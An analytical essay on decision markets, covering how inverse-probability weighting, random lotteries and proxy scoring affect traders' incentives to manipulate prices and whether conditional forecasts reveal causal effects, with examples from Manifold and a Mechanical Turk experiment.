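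Suppose the manager hiring a developer opens each market at 50% and pays traders $1,000 per unit of quadratic score. Before weighting, the most the manager can owe is $250. Weighting raises this to $2,500 if the developer had only a 10% chance of being hired, and to $250,000 if the chance was 0.1%.

Chen and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing the probabilities. The smallest chance the manager can afford to give each action is the worst-case unweighted payment for that action divided by the budget. The remaining probability goes to the preferred action. With $2,500 and two developers, each must have at least a 10% chance, so the manager can hire the favourite 90% of the time. With ten developers and the same budget, the minimum chances already add up to 100%, so the forecasts have no influence on the choice. To hire the favourite out of ten 99% of the time, the manager would need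 $225,000 in reserve.

Rare scores are also noisy. A score *s* divided by *ε* appears with probability *ε*, so its average square is *ε* × *s*²/*ε*², or *s*²/*ε*. The variance of the weighted score is therefore

E[*s*²]/*ε* − (E[*s*])²,

which grows roughly as 1/*ε*. The table gives the standard deviation for an honest forecast of a 70% event under the quadratic rule, whose average score is −0.21 at every rate. It also shows the outside gain that would offset an unweighted penalty of 0.1.

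| Chance of scoring | Outside gain that offsets the penalty | Standard deviation of the weighted score | Forecasts needed to get 1,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | not applicable | 0.18 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.011 | 0.86 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 2.8 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 8.8 | 1,000,000 |

Adding 0.21 to every score before weighting removes some of this noise without changing the best report. At a scoring rate of 1%, it lowers the standard deviation from 2.8 to 1.8. But the noise still grows as scoring becomes rarer, and adding a constant doesn't recover the missing outcomes.

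The shortage of outcomes matters most when the errors are moderate. A forecaster that predicts 80% when the true probability is 70% loses an average of 0.01 per scored forecast, but the difference between its score and an honest one varies from event to event with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The average loss reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 scored forecasts. If 1% of forecasts are scored, that requires about 34,000 questions, and if 0.1% are scored, about 340,000.

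### Capped weights, cautious forecasters and unpaid debts

One way to limit the rewards is to cap the weights. If the forecaster can't influence the lottery, a cap keeps honesty optimal but weakens the incentive for it. If the full weight is 1,000 and the cap is 100, each forecast counts for a tenth as much as it should, so an outside gain a tenth as large is enough to justify a lie.

In a decision market, a cap on the weights can make lying profitable even for a trader with no outside interest. The trader in the earlier example agrees with developer B's price of 80% but thinks A's should be 70% instead of 60%. The manager hires the developer with the higher price 90% of the time, so the other developer's market needs a weight of 10. If the manager caps the weight at 2, an honest correction to A's price earns only 0.002 on average. If the trader also pushes B's price just below 70%, so that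 A has the higher price, the correction earns 0.01 and the lie about B loses 0.002, for a total of 0.008. For this trader, lying is more profitable than honesty at any cap below 5. For a trader who believes A's chance is 75%, it is more profitable at any cap below 9, because a smaller lie about B is enough. As A's believed chance approaches 80%, the cap needed to prevent lying approaches the full weight of 10.

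Full weights have a different problem because people treat large gambles differently from small ones. Suppose a forecaster has $10,000 in savings and values each doubling of wealth equally, a standard model of risk aversion. The organiser pays $10 × (1 − the quadratic penalty), so a perfect forecast earns $10. If the forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, the best report is within a hundredth of a percentage point of 70%. If the organiser scores one forecast in a thousand and raises the top payment to $10,000, the best report falls to about 66%. With a top payment of $100,000, it would be about 63%. Even with a fair lottery and no outside interest, the forecaster moves towards 50% to reduce the gap between the payment if the event happens and the payment if it doesn't.

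Limited liability has the opposite effect. Suppose a market price is 50%, a trader thinks this is right, and the organiser pays $100 per unit of quadratic improvement. If the trader moves the price to 100%, it gains $25 if the event happens and loses $75 if it doesn't, so it should leave the price alone. With a weight of 1,000, the figures are $25,000 and $75,000. But if the trader has only $10,000 to lose, moving the price to 100% earns it $7,500 on average whenever the market counts, even though it knows nothing that the market doesn't. A prize for the top forecaster creates a similar incentive, because losers forfeit nothing extra for being badly wrong. Lovén and colleagues cite research by Witkowski and others which found that winner-take-all contests lead forecasters to exaggerate.

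The organiser could require a $75,000 deposit, but few traders would pay it. Wang and Pfeiffer's securities-based design avoids this problem by selling shares. Each share pays 1 divided by the action's probability if the organiser takes that action and the stated outcome follows. Otherwise it pays nothing, so a trader cannot lose more than the purchase price.

Using shares instead of scores moves risk to the organiser. In one of Wang and Pfeiffer's examples, a trader moves the forecast for one action from 50% to 88%, and for another from 50% to 27%, under the logarithmic rule. If the first action has a 10% chance of being taken and the units are dollars, the trader could lose about $14 in a market based on scores, and the organiser about $6. With shares, the trader pays $2.05 and can lose no more, but the organiser could lose about $18. The organiser also can't cap its losses in advance,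 because traders may buy any number of shares in an unlikely action. Traders lose the money they spent on actions not taken, which an ordinary decision market would refund. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest having outside insurers take on part of the risk through trades that leave the forecasts unchanged.

### Spot checks and random funding

Rare scoring is already used where checking a forecast is expensive. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, to forecast whether more than 6,000 claims from the social and behavioural sciences would hold up. Other researchers could test only about 250 of them, roughly 100 with new data and 150 with existing data. If traders could guess which claims would be tested, they might ignore the rest, so the project used a decision market with weighted payoffs. In the simplest version,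 every claim has a 5% chance of being tested, and a bet on a tested claim pays 20 times as much.

Getting people to take part was also difficult. In the first round, 218 active traders made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, or fewer than six trades per claim. Results also took about a year. To pay people sooner, Liu and colleagues gave monthly prizes based on "surrogate" scores, which compare each forecast with an outcome estimated from everyone's forecasts and correct for the estimate's error rate. Participation rose after the prizes began. The surrogate scores match the true ones on average only under certain assumptions about the forecasters, so real outcomes are still needed to check them.

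When the organiser can run more tests, only a small share of them need to be random. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* describes a market in which 162 social scientists traded on 41 studies. The organisers promised to replicate 26 of them, made up of the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the 17 in the middle, which each had about a 12% chance of being picked. The findings replicated in 83% of the top group and 33% of the bottom group, so the prices were informative.

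Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, suggests a similar scheme for funding research. A funder collects proposals for a hundred large medical or social trials and opens a market on the result of each. It then funds a random 5% of them, pays out the bets on those, and refunds all the others. It uses the remaining forecasts to choose another 10% to fund. Choosing at random does little harm here because even a randomly chosen proposal is likely to be worth funding. It would do far more harm where one of the options is dangerous, and Dynomight hopes that NATO would not decide at random whether to declare a no-fly zone.

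Randomising in only one direction does less harm. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* proposes that an organisation governed by decision markets randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have adopted, so that it never has to adopt one that the market forecasts to be harmful. However, these random rejections help only with forecasts of what happens if a proposal is rejected, not if it is adopted.

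### Money tied up in markets that rarely count

A market that the organiser will probably cancel is unattractive to traders, even if the organiser refunds their bets. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, an online post defending Hanson's proposal for government by decision markets, considers a scheme that cancels 99.9% of markets and decides the rest at random. An organiser who would normally offer traders a $10,000 subsidy would have to offer $10 million, payable only if the market isn't cancelled. According to the post, an insurer would provide the $10 million for about $10,010.

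That price looks too low. With a million independent clients, the insurer would earn $10 million from the $10 margins, but its total payouts would typically differ from the expected total by more than $300 million. That difference is only about 3% of the expected total, so a premium a few hundred dollars higher might be enough, and the main point still holds.

A commenter on the post proposed a way to do without the insurer. An organiser runs a thousand markets on different questions and announces that it will cancel all but one, chosen at random. The organiser then pays exactly one subsidy. Traders can also use the same money in every market, since only one set of bets will count. Someone with $1,000 can bet $1,000 on each of the thousand questions and never owe more than $1,000.

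This solves the capital problem for people who trade on many questions. It does less for a specialist in only one of them, who must still do all the research for a one-in-a-thousand chance of being paid. Larger stakes can make up for this on average, but as other commenters noted, most people would want extra compensation for such a gamble. The arrangement also needs one organiser or exchange with a thousand questions ready at the same time.

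Without shared capital, small pricing errors may not be worth correcting. Suppose a share costs 50 cents, a trader thinks it is worth 60, and the market has a 0.5% chance of counting. The trader's expected profit is 0.05 cents. If the money is locked up for a month before the draw and could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, the lost interest is about 0.2 cents. The trader would need a mispricing of about 42 cents to break even. If the organiser holds the draw the next day, the trader needs only 1.4 cents. Much of the cost therefore comes from the delay before the draw.

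Someone with an outside interest has a stronger reason to tie up money. Suppose two contractors compete for a public contract that would bring the winner $1 million in profit, and markets forecast how well each would do the work. In 99% of cases, officials cancel the bets and choose the contractor with the higher forecast 80% of the time. In the remaining 1%, they choose by coin toss and settle the bets on the chosen contractor. The worse contractor can bet on itself to keep its forecast above its rival's. This raises its chance of winning from 20% to 80% when there is no coin toss, which is worth $594,000 on average. Its bets count only 0.5% of the time, so it could lose almost $119 million when they do and still break even on average. This example applies the inequality from the start of this section to a market.

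Other traders have a reason to bet against the contractor, since its losses would be their gains. But they profit only when the bets count, and they have to lock up large sums until the draw, while the contractor benefits whenever officials follow the price.

One proposed reply is "lottery collateral", where a provider sells claims that pay out only if the draw selects a particular market. With a 0.5% chance of selection, a claim to 50 cents should cost about a quarter of a cent, and a trader can use it in place of a 50-cent deposit. The interest lost over a month is negligible. The provider can limit its risk by selling claims on many markets that can't all be selected at once. Lottery collateral is safer than letting people bet without a deposit and billing them after the draw, because some of them wouldn't pay.

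Lottery collateral works only if the provider's markup is low. A trader who has found a 10-cent mispricing expects to earn 0.05 cents on a claim that costs 0.25 cents, so they can pay a markup of up to 20%. For a 1-cent mispricing, the limit is 2%. The claims also don't reduce the contractor's outside interest. They make it cheaper to bet against the contractor, but a trader still has to know enough to place that bet.

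### Scoring against a stand-in

All these schemes still require some random decisions. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids them by scoring forecasts against something the decision maker can observe whichever action is taken. Suppose a manager is choosing between two products and has private evidence, such as the result of a small test, about whether one of them will succeed. The manager asks experts to predict the test result rather than whether each product will succeed. The manager then scores their forecasts against the result, combines the forecasts with it, and always launches the product that looks better. The choice of product doesn't affect anyone's score, so the experts can't improve their scores by influencing it.

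Wang and Pfeiffer tested this with simulated learning agents. Each agent received a signal about one of two actions, and the signal was correct two-thirds of the time. The decision maker had a similar signal. After about five million rounds, a system with three agents chose as well as a statistical model given every signal.

Using the decision maker's signal as a stand-in for the real outcome weakens the agent's incentive to forecast accurately. An agent with a favourable signal should think the action has a 67% chance of success. But the decision maker's signal is also wrong a third of the time, so the agent should give only a 56% chance that it is favourable. Under the quadratic rule, moving a forecast from 50% to 67% raises the average score by 0.028 when scored against the real outcome, while moving it from 50% to 56% adds only 0.003 when scored against the signal. The incentive is about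 as strong as if the agent were scored against real outcomes one time in nine. Larger payments can make up the difference, but they also make the scores noisier.

The method also needs a stand-in that is related to whether the action will succeed and whose errors are independent of the experts' errors. If the manager's test and the experts' information share a flaw, the experts can score well by predicting the flaw. The manager must also report the test result honestly and commit to it before seeing the forecasts, or the experts could influence the result that determines their scores. For managers with no information of their own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest getting the stand-in from an adviser who receives a share of the profits, or from two people whose reports are checked against each other. None of these people may collude with the experts. An expert who wants one of the products to win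 still has a reason to lie, and the penalty for lying depends on how closely the stand-in tracks the truth.

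## Does an honest conditional forecast say what an action would cause?

A predictor can honestly report what happens when people take an action and still mislead someone deciding whether to take it. In the earlier hospital example, 80% of patients would recover with a new treatment and 50% without it. Suppose half the patients are mildly ill and half are severely ill, and doctors give the new treatment to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

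| Patients | Recovery with treatment | Recovery without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 95% | 80% |
| Severely ill | 65% | 20% |
| All, if the hospital treats at random | 80% | 50% |
| All, if doctors choose whom to treat | 68% | 74% |

The treatment helps both severely and less severely ill patients, but treated patients recover less often than untreated ones because most of them were already severely ill. If an AI predictor has no data on how ill each patient is, and the hospital scores it on patients whose treatment the doctors chose, it scores best by forecasting recovery rates of 68% for treated patients and 74% for untreated ones. These are honest conditional forecasts, but a hospital that read them as the effects of treating or not treating patients would abandon a good treatment.

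The first kind of probability is usually written P(*Y* | *A*), the chance of outcome *Y* in the cases where *A* happens. The second is written P(*Y* | do(*A*)), the chance of *Y* if someone brings *A* about regardless of the circumstances. Proper scoring rules and cancelled bets reward forecasts of the first kind. A critic in a discussion on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, pointed out that even a trader who cares only about causes has to bet on P(*Y* | *A*), because that is how the market pays out.

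The fact that a forecast is scored can be evidence about the outcome. This problem is separate from both kinds of steering, since it arises even when no report affects anything.

### What an action reveals

In 2022, traders on a play-money market put the chance that anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Dynomight calculated from related markets that the chance without a no-fly zone was 5.4%. Traders could have expected NATO and Russian planes to clash and the conflict to escalate. They may also have thought that only unusually aggressive leaders would declare a no-fly zone, and that such leaders would take other risks, such as sending in tanks. In that case, the difference between the two probabilities overstates the danger of the no-fly zone itself.

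Researchers and forecasters have long known about this problem. In an early set of slides, *Conditional Markets*, Hanson listed "decision selection bias" as a potential problem. The 2015 online post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* used an imagined presidential election to argue that a society governed by such markets could make the wrong choice.

People still infer causal effects from prices, sometimes with good reason. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) estimated from betting prices that the candidate Graham Platner was lowering the Democrats' chance of winning an election by about 10 percentage points, compared with an unknown replacement. The method compares the movements of two prices. If some news raises the chance that Platner drops out by 30 points and the Democrats' chance of winning by 3, then his dropping out appears to raise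 their chance by 3/30, or 10 points. According to the post, this assumes the news didn't also change the Democrats' prospects in some other way, and trading the conditional forecasts directly would be better.

Trading directly on the two forecasts would remove the need to infer them from other prices. But if Platner would be most likely to drop out after a scandal that also hurt the party, the price conditional on his dropping out would reflect the damage from the scandal.

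### The coin market

In 2025 Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, tested a thought experiment by Dynomight. Bailey set up a market in which the two probabilities were far apart and everyone could calculate both.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it's heads. Each coin has its own market, which pays $1 a share for heads. A day before the markets close, the organiser reveals which way coin B lands. After they close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and cancels all bets on the other.

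Before the reveal, coin A is slightly more likely to land heads. But traders quickly pushed coin B's price to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article in the site's newsletter. Another user created more markets based on the first two, hoping to correct the price, but the gap remained.

The traders had good reason to pay this much. Let *x* be the price of a share in B before the reveal, and let *c* be the chance that the organiser cancels B's market if B turns out to be all tails. If B is all heads, assume that its price rises above A's, so the organiser flips it and the share pays $1. If B is all tails, the buyer gets *x* back with probability *c* and nothing otherwise. The buyer breaks even when

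*x* = 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × *c* × *x*,

which gives

*x* = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41*c*).

If there is no chance of a refund, the share is worth 59 cents. If *c* is 50%, it is worth 74.2 cents, and if a refund is certain, it is worth a full dollar. A price of 90 cents implies that *c* is 84%, so traders would have to think there was a 16% chance of the market flipping a coin that everyone knew would land tails. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson analysed a version in which the market is as likely to make the wrong choice when B is all heads as when it is all tails. There, 90 cents corresponds to an error rate of about 14%.

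The break-even price is exactly the probability that coin B lands heads given that the organiser flips it, so the traders honestly answered the question the market paid them to answer. But 90% overstates the chance that choosing coin B would produce heads by 31 points.

This was one market with play money, and traders who knew the thought experiment may have expected the price to rise. The 84% figure assumes that traders were only calculating the value of a share, so it does not measure what they believed. The newsletter article also notes that the setup is artificial. Real decision makers rarely know the exact odds, and an outside party rarely reveals the answer just before the choice.

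The high early price also did not lead to a bad choice, because once the organiser had revealed coin B, the prices reflected its true chance of heads. Waiting for the reveal gives a 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 83.6% chance of heads, which is much better than flipping either coin immediately.

### Does it help to put the market in charge?

Hanson calls government by decision markets "futarchy". Voters choose the goals, and market prices determine which policies would achieve them. Hanson agrees that the early price of coin B was badly biased, but attributes this to the order of events. Traders set the price before new information arrives, and someone then uses that information to make a decision. The early price therefore averages over only the futures in which the new information favours coin B.

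If the decision depends only on the prices when it is made, it can't reveal anything that those prices don't already include, so the conditional and causal forecasts agree. *Decision Selection Bias* recommends letting the market decide directly, or having the decision makers trade so that the prices include what they know. It also recommends measuring prices over a short, announced period and paying more for information just beforehand, so that traders don't hold it back.

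In that post's example, traders know only the range of values a company might have if its board keeps or fires the chief executive, but the board will know the exact values when it decides. The price conditional on each choice then averages only the cases in which that choice is better. For one pattern of possible values, the price is higher conditional on keeping the executive, even though the traders' own best estimate is that the company would be worth more if the board fired the executive. Hanson chose this pattern as a worst case and found that most other patterns didn't cause this reversal. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how often real decisions follow the bad patterns.

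The right moment to decide can be hard to announce in advance. Hanson also analyses a harder version of the coin market, in which the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30 every day. The organiser immediately flips the higher-priced coin on a 1, and reveals what coin B is on a 2. The two events are equally likely to come first, so a share in B is worth 0.59/0.795, or 74.2 cents. If the 1 comes first, the organiser flips coin B, although coin A has a slightly better chance.

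That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the same rule can lead to a much worse one. If coin B had only a 45% chance of being all heads, its shares would be worth 62 cents, and the market would still choose it over a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

Hanson's solution is to hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. Flipping A would trade at 60 cents and flipping B at 59. If the organiser loses nothing by waiting and can delay until the reveal, waiting would trade at about 84 cents, so the recommendation would be to wait.

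It is also hard to ensure that a decision depends only on prices. Dynomight imagines a billionaire who has just bought a company with a terrible chief executive, and who is rumoured to hate the executive and want to ruin the company out of spite. If the billionaire fires the executive, traders will take this as confirmation of the rumours. Letting the billionaire trade wouldn't help much, since someone secretly planning to destroy the company wouldn't want to reveal it through prices. It would help if the market made the decision, because traders would then learn nothing about the billionaire from the firing.

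A commenter on Overcoming Bias described a case where a hostile buyer might take over a company and fire an executive. The market price conditional on the firing would then include the damage from the takeover. Hanson replied that the market should instead be conditional on the board approving the firing, because the board controls that decision. The commenter answered that the buyer might replace the board too. Hanson's answer works only while the people consulting the market control the decision.

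### Can a market create its own misleading signal?

Other critics argue that conditional forecasts can differ from causal ones even when a market has full control over the decision. Suppose a company will be worth $100 a share if business is good next year and $60 if it is bad, with equal chances, and that a lavish new headquarters would reduce either value by $5. Suppose the market approves the headquarters 90% of the time when business will be good and 10% of the time when it will be bad. Shares would then be worth $91 on average after approval and $64 after rejection. Honest conditional prices would therefore favour the headquarters, even though every trader knows that building it would lower the value of the shares.

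This can happen even if nobody outside the market has secret information. Different traders have different pieces of news about the business, and approval might become a sign of optimism simply because they expect it to be one. In the same way, a market might reject a helpful rescue loan because approving it would be a sign of trouble.

However, the 90% and 10% are assumptions, and it isn't clear that trading would keep them in place. Suppose approval has become almost certain, so it is no longer evidence about business. A share conditional on approval is then worth $75. Traders still think rejection would be a terrible sign, so they price a share conditional on rejection at $64. A trader with enough money could buy rejection shares until their price passed $75. The market would then reject the headquarters because of that trader's purchases, which aren't evidence about business. Rejection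 shares would be worth $80 on average, so the trader would make a profit and the company would avoid the waste.

This works only if the trader isn't buying from people who know more. Those who have heard that business will be bad are the most eager to sell rejection shares, so the trader might pay $80 for shares worth $60. Whether anyone corrects the price depends on how traders' information differs and how much money each can afford to risk. Forecasts from a market that determines the decision are therefore not guaranteed to be causal, but the headquarters example doesn't show that such markets normally lead to bad choices.

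There is little direct evidence. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes a later contest in which a decision market played rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles. In each round, Tumbles committed to a move, traders bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played rock, paper or scissors, and Manifold played the move with the highest price. The market won the best-of-seven match 4–3, even though Tumbles knew which move would win each round and could trade for part of it. A player choosing at random would have an even chance of winning the match, so the result is very weak evidence, and the article expresses doubt that the contest was a meaningful test.

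### Why changing the payouts is not enough

No payout formula can fix the problem if the organiser always cancels the bets when the price ends up below some cutoff.

The reason, which also explains Chen and colleagues' result on full support, is that a formula can't reward forecasts of outcomes that never occur. Suppose two traders each think the market for a project has a 50% chance of closing above the cutoff, and that if it does, the project has a 70% chance of success. If the company went ahead after a low price, one thinks the chance of success would be 30% and the other thinks 10%. Their overall estimates of success are therefore 50% and 40%, but any bid has the same expected payout for both.

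The argument doesn't apply if the organiser sometimes goes ahead despite a low price. It also doesn't prove that the market will choose badly, since the market chooses correctly as long as the best option has the highest price when the decision is made.

### Settling bets only on random decisions

The lottery that removes the incentive to steer the decision also makes the forecasts estimates of what each action would cause. In Dynomight's version, the decision maker rolls a 20-sided die after the market closes. If it lands on 20, a fair coin toss chooses the action, and the bets on that action count. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker can follow the prices.

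In the coin market, this gives bets on B a 1 in 40 chance of counting, whether B is all heads or all tails. The break-even price *x* satisfies

*x* = (1/40) × 0.59 + (39/40) × *x*,

so *x* is 0.59. A refund is no longer more likely when coin B is bad, so it doesn't protect the buyer from the bad case. After the reveal, the price will jump to $1 or fall to zero, but until then it will be 59 cents, just below coin A's price.

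As with the two television shows, occasionally making the less favoured choice isn't enough without weights. The table compares four versions of the coin market.

| How the organiser chooses the coin and settles bets | Value of a share in B before the reveal |
|---|---|
| Always flips the higher-priced coin | $1.00 |
| Flips the lower-priced coin 10% of the time, with ordinary bets | $0.93 |
| Flips the lower-priced coin 10% of the time, with inverse-probability weights | $0.59 |
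| Settles bets only when a lottery chooses the coin | $0.59 |

In the second row, the organiser flips coin B 90% of the time if it is all heads and 10% of the time if it is all tails. The chance of heads given a flip is therefore 0.531/(0.531 + 0.041), or 93%. The weights in the third row multiply the rare losses on an all-tails coin by 10 and the common gains on an all-heads coin by only 1/0.9, so a buyer's expected profit is exactly 0.59 − *x*.

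Inverse-probability weighting therefore corrects the causal error as well as the incentive to steer the condition. But the weights must reflect everything that connects the decision to the outcome. They would be wrong if the organiser calculated them from prices alone but also avoided coin B because of a private tip. The lottery in the fourth row avoids this problem because neither prices nor private information can affect it.

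*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* defends the same kind of lottery and also claims that real markets already work this way to some extent. People and institutions sometimes ignore prices or act unpredictably, so traders have to allow for bad actions that a perfectly sensible decision maker would reverse. This is true, but the second row of the table suggests that a little unpredictability doesn't help much. Real unpredictability may also not be random in the required sense. A leader who ignores the markets is probably different from one who doesn't, so the choice to ignore them still reveals something about the leader.

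Readers of that post raised limits that apply even to a true lottery. A lottery works only for actions the decision maker controls, so a company can't use one to learn what would happen if a rival sued. It is also hard to use for achievements rather than attempts. A writer can toss a coin to decide whether to attempt a popular novel, but not whether to succeed. The novel may succeed mostly in worlds where readers are already interested in its subject, so a forecast conditional on success would again partly reflect that existing interest.

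The lottery also doesn't stop the world from reacting to the prices. A commenter on the post showed this with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a player can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A very good judge of behaviour has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expects the player to leave the open one.

Suppose the player runs one market on whether the closed box is full if they take it alone and another on whether it is full if they take both. The player settles these markets only when they choose at random, and otherwise follows the prices. If the judge can't foresee the random choices, it fills the box according to what the player usually does. A random choice can't change what is already in the box, so both markets should have the same price. With equal prices, the player takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The judge expects this and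 leaves the closed box empty, so both prices fall to zero.

The prices correctly show that taking the second box doesn't empty the first. But the first box is empty because of how the player uses the prices, and comparing the two markets doesn't reveal this. A lottery stops an action from being evidence about the outcome, but the prediction itself can still affect the outcome (performative prediction).

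### The same lottery for an AI predictor

The argument doesn't depend on betting, so it also applies to an AI system that earns a score instead of money. Suppose the hospital randomly picks one patient in a hundred after the predictor has given its forecasts. For those patients only, it tosses a coin to decide on treatment and scores the forecast for the option it used. Because both choices are random, the treated and untreated patients in this group are as likely to be severely ill as any others. The predictor's best forecasts are then 80% with treatment and 50% without it, instead of 68% and 74%.

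The hospital also has to keep random and ordinary cases separate in training. If it scored the predictor on every patient without indicating which treatments it had chosen at random, the best report for treated patients would be about 68.1%, because one random case among 99 ordinary ones barely changes the average.

For a counterfactual oracle, the lottery determines whether the answer is hidden, rather than which treatment is given. If the lottery is fair, the forecast shows what hiding the answer would cause, not just what tends to happen when people hide it.

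These forecasts are averages over everything the predictor can't observe. A doctor who knows that a patient is severely ill should expect treatment to raise the chance of recovery from 20% to 65%, not from the average 50% to 80%. The lottery removes the misleading connection between illness and treatment, but the predictor still lacks the doctor's information.

### Rejecting at random but never adopting at random

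Hanson proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of approved changes, which avoids randomly adopting bad ones. A reader of *Decision Selection Bias* asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random.

The headquarters example shows that they would. Under the earlier assumptions, the market approves the headquarters half the time, and business is going to be good in 90% of those cases. If the company randomly rejects 5% of these approvals, shares are worth an average of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = $96 after a random rejection and $91 after an approval. The $5 difference equals the cost of the headquarters.

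But if bets on rejection count after every rejection, the random rejections are too few to change the average much. The average value after rejection is then about $65.50, so the headquarters still appears to add more than $25 a share.

Even with the right bets, random rejection measures the effect only in cases where the market would have approved the change. Suppose the headquarters would still cost $5 a share if business were good, but would add $20 if it were bad, perhaps because the company could rent out the space. The average effect would be a gain of $7.50. But most approvals come when business is going to be good, so comparing approvals with random rejections would show a loss of $2.50, which is correct for the cases the market approves but not for the proposal in general.

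Proposals that the market never approves stay untested, since no bet on their adoption ever counts. For example, the market would never approve a helpful rescue loan that looks like a sign of trouble, and random rejections would never reveal the mistake. Using the corrected prices to make the decision also creates a problem. If prices of $96 against $91 led the market to reject every headquarters, no approvals would be left to reject at random, and nothing would keep the $96 forecast accurate. The company could avoid this by having its board make a provisional choice without looking at the prices, then randomly rejecting some of the projects it approved.

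Random rejection is also not always the cautious choice. For a company about to run out of money, rejecting a rescue loan may be its most drastic option.

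## Do human traders manipulate conditional markets in practice?

The theory assumes that traders find and tell every profitable lie. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested whether people do this. The participants, recruited through the online labour market Mechanical Turk, had no stake in the decision apart from their trading profits.

### The urn experiment

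Each participant saw two urns of 100 balls, knew whether each held 32 or 68 black ones, and could trade in a separate market on each urn. An automated decision maker's goal was to draw a black ball, and its only information about the urns' contents was the market prices. Participants traded with an automated market maker based on the logarithmic scoring rule, and the researchers varied the starting prices over eight rounds.

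Suppose urn A has 68 black balls and a price of 68 cents, while urn B has 32 black balls and a price of 80 cents. If the decision maker draws from the urn with the higher price, a participant who corrects B's price to 32 cents earns nothing, because the draw comes from A and the market on B is void. A participant who also pushes A's price below 32 cents gets paid for the correction, because the decision maker then draws from B, the worse urn. In the experiment, manipulation earned, on average, about five times as much as honest trading.

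Teschner and colleagues made the opportunity to manipulate easy to find. They excluded nearly half the potential participants for failing a test on the rules, and the trading screen showed the expected payout in each market.

In the first experiment each participant traded alone, under one of four decision rules.

| Decision rule | Participants | Worse urn ended with the higher price | Wrong choices under the rule itself |
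|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | not applicable |
| Toss a coin | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Lottery favouring the higher price | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always take the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Under the first two rules, prices can't affect the decision, so nobody gains by manipulating them. The worse urn still often ended with the higher price, so traders made many mistakes even when they had no reason to mislead.

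In the rounds where manipulation could pay, the pricing errors in the two markets totaled about 33.4 points when the decision maker drew from both urns. They were 5.7 points larger when it always chose the urn with the higher price and 5.8 points larger under the lottery. In the other rounds, the rules made no detectable difference. Since all four groups had the same information, this is good evidence that some participants manipulated prices on purpose.

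Most traders did not manipulate the market. The regression estimates imply that, in the rounds where manipulation was profitable, the worse urn ended with the higher price about a fifth of the time when the decision maker drew from both urns, and about a quarter of the time when it always chose the urn with the higher price. A trader who maximised expected profit would have given the worse urn the higher price every time. If every deliberate manipulation succeeded, only about one participant in ten would have had to manipulate to produce the difference between the two rates.

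### Why the lottery did not test the theorem

Teschner and colleagues conclude that making the decision partly random leads to worse choices without reducing manipulation. But the theorem that random decisions can make honesty optimal in a decision market relies on inverse-probability weighting, and their paper describes no such weighting. The market on the chosen urn paid out normally, and the other market was void. Participants also didn't know how likely the lottery was to pick the lower-priced urn.

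Without weights, theory predicts that manipulation will continue. In a hypothetical example with the same two urns, the lottery picks A two-thirds of the time when the prices are 68 and 32 cents, and the odds become more even as the prices get closer. The table compares honest trading with a lie that brings the prices closer together.

| Final prices | Chance that the draw comes from B | Expected profit without weights | Expected profit with weights |
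|---|---|---|---|
| A 68 cents, B 32 cents (honest) | 33% | 0.180 | 0.539 |
| A 52 cents, B 43 cents | 46% | 0.206 | 0.461 |

Adding weights turns the lie's profit into a loss. If one market offers more profit than the other, a small enough lie is almost always profitable under an unweighted lottery of this kind, because the penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the lie's size. The similar errors in the last two groups are therefore not evidence against the theorem.

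The lottery picked the worse urn in 40.2% of cases mostly because of how random the researchers made it. The worse urn had the higher price in 21.5% of cases, which implies that the lottery picked the higher-priced urn only about two-thirds of the time. If it had done so 99% of the time, the same prices would have produced wrong choices in about 22% of cases.

A weighted lottery could have led to fewer mistakes than always choosing the urn with the higher price, which had a mistake rate of 21.8%. Under the coin toss, the worse urn had the higher price in 18.9% of cases. If participants were equally accurate under a weighted lottery, the decision maker would make mistakes less than 21.8% of the time as long as it picked the lower-priced urn less than about 5% of the time. But at 5%, the rare payments would be 20 times their normal size, and no participant in this experiment faced payments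 that large.

### Adding a second trader

The second experiment put participants in pairs, with 92 people under the coin toss and 94 under the rule of always taking the higher price. A second trader makes manipulation risky, because if one trader pushes down the price of the better urn, the other can profit by pushing it back up. But each round ended at a fixed time, so a trader could still try to make the last move.

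Teschner and colleagues found no difference between the two rules and concluded that a second trader eliminates manipulation, but their estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. In the rounds where manipulation could pay, the estimated effect of the higher-price rule on pricing errors was −0.6 points, with a standard error of 5.0. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +9 points, which includes the 5.7-point effect from the first experiment. An experiment this imprecise would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect of that size.

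The experiment also did not test the lottery with pairs of traders, so it provides no evidence about how traders who can correct each other behave under a partly random rule.

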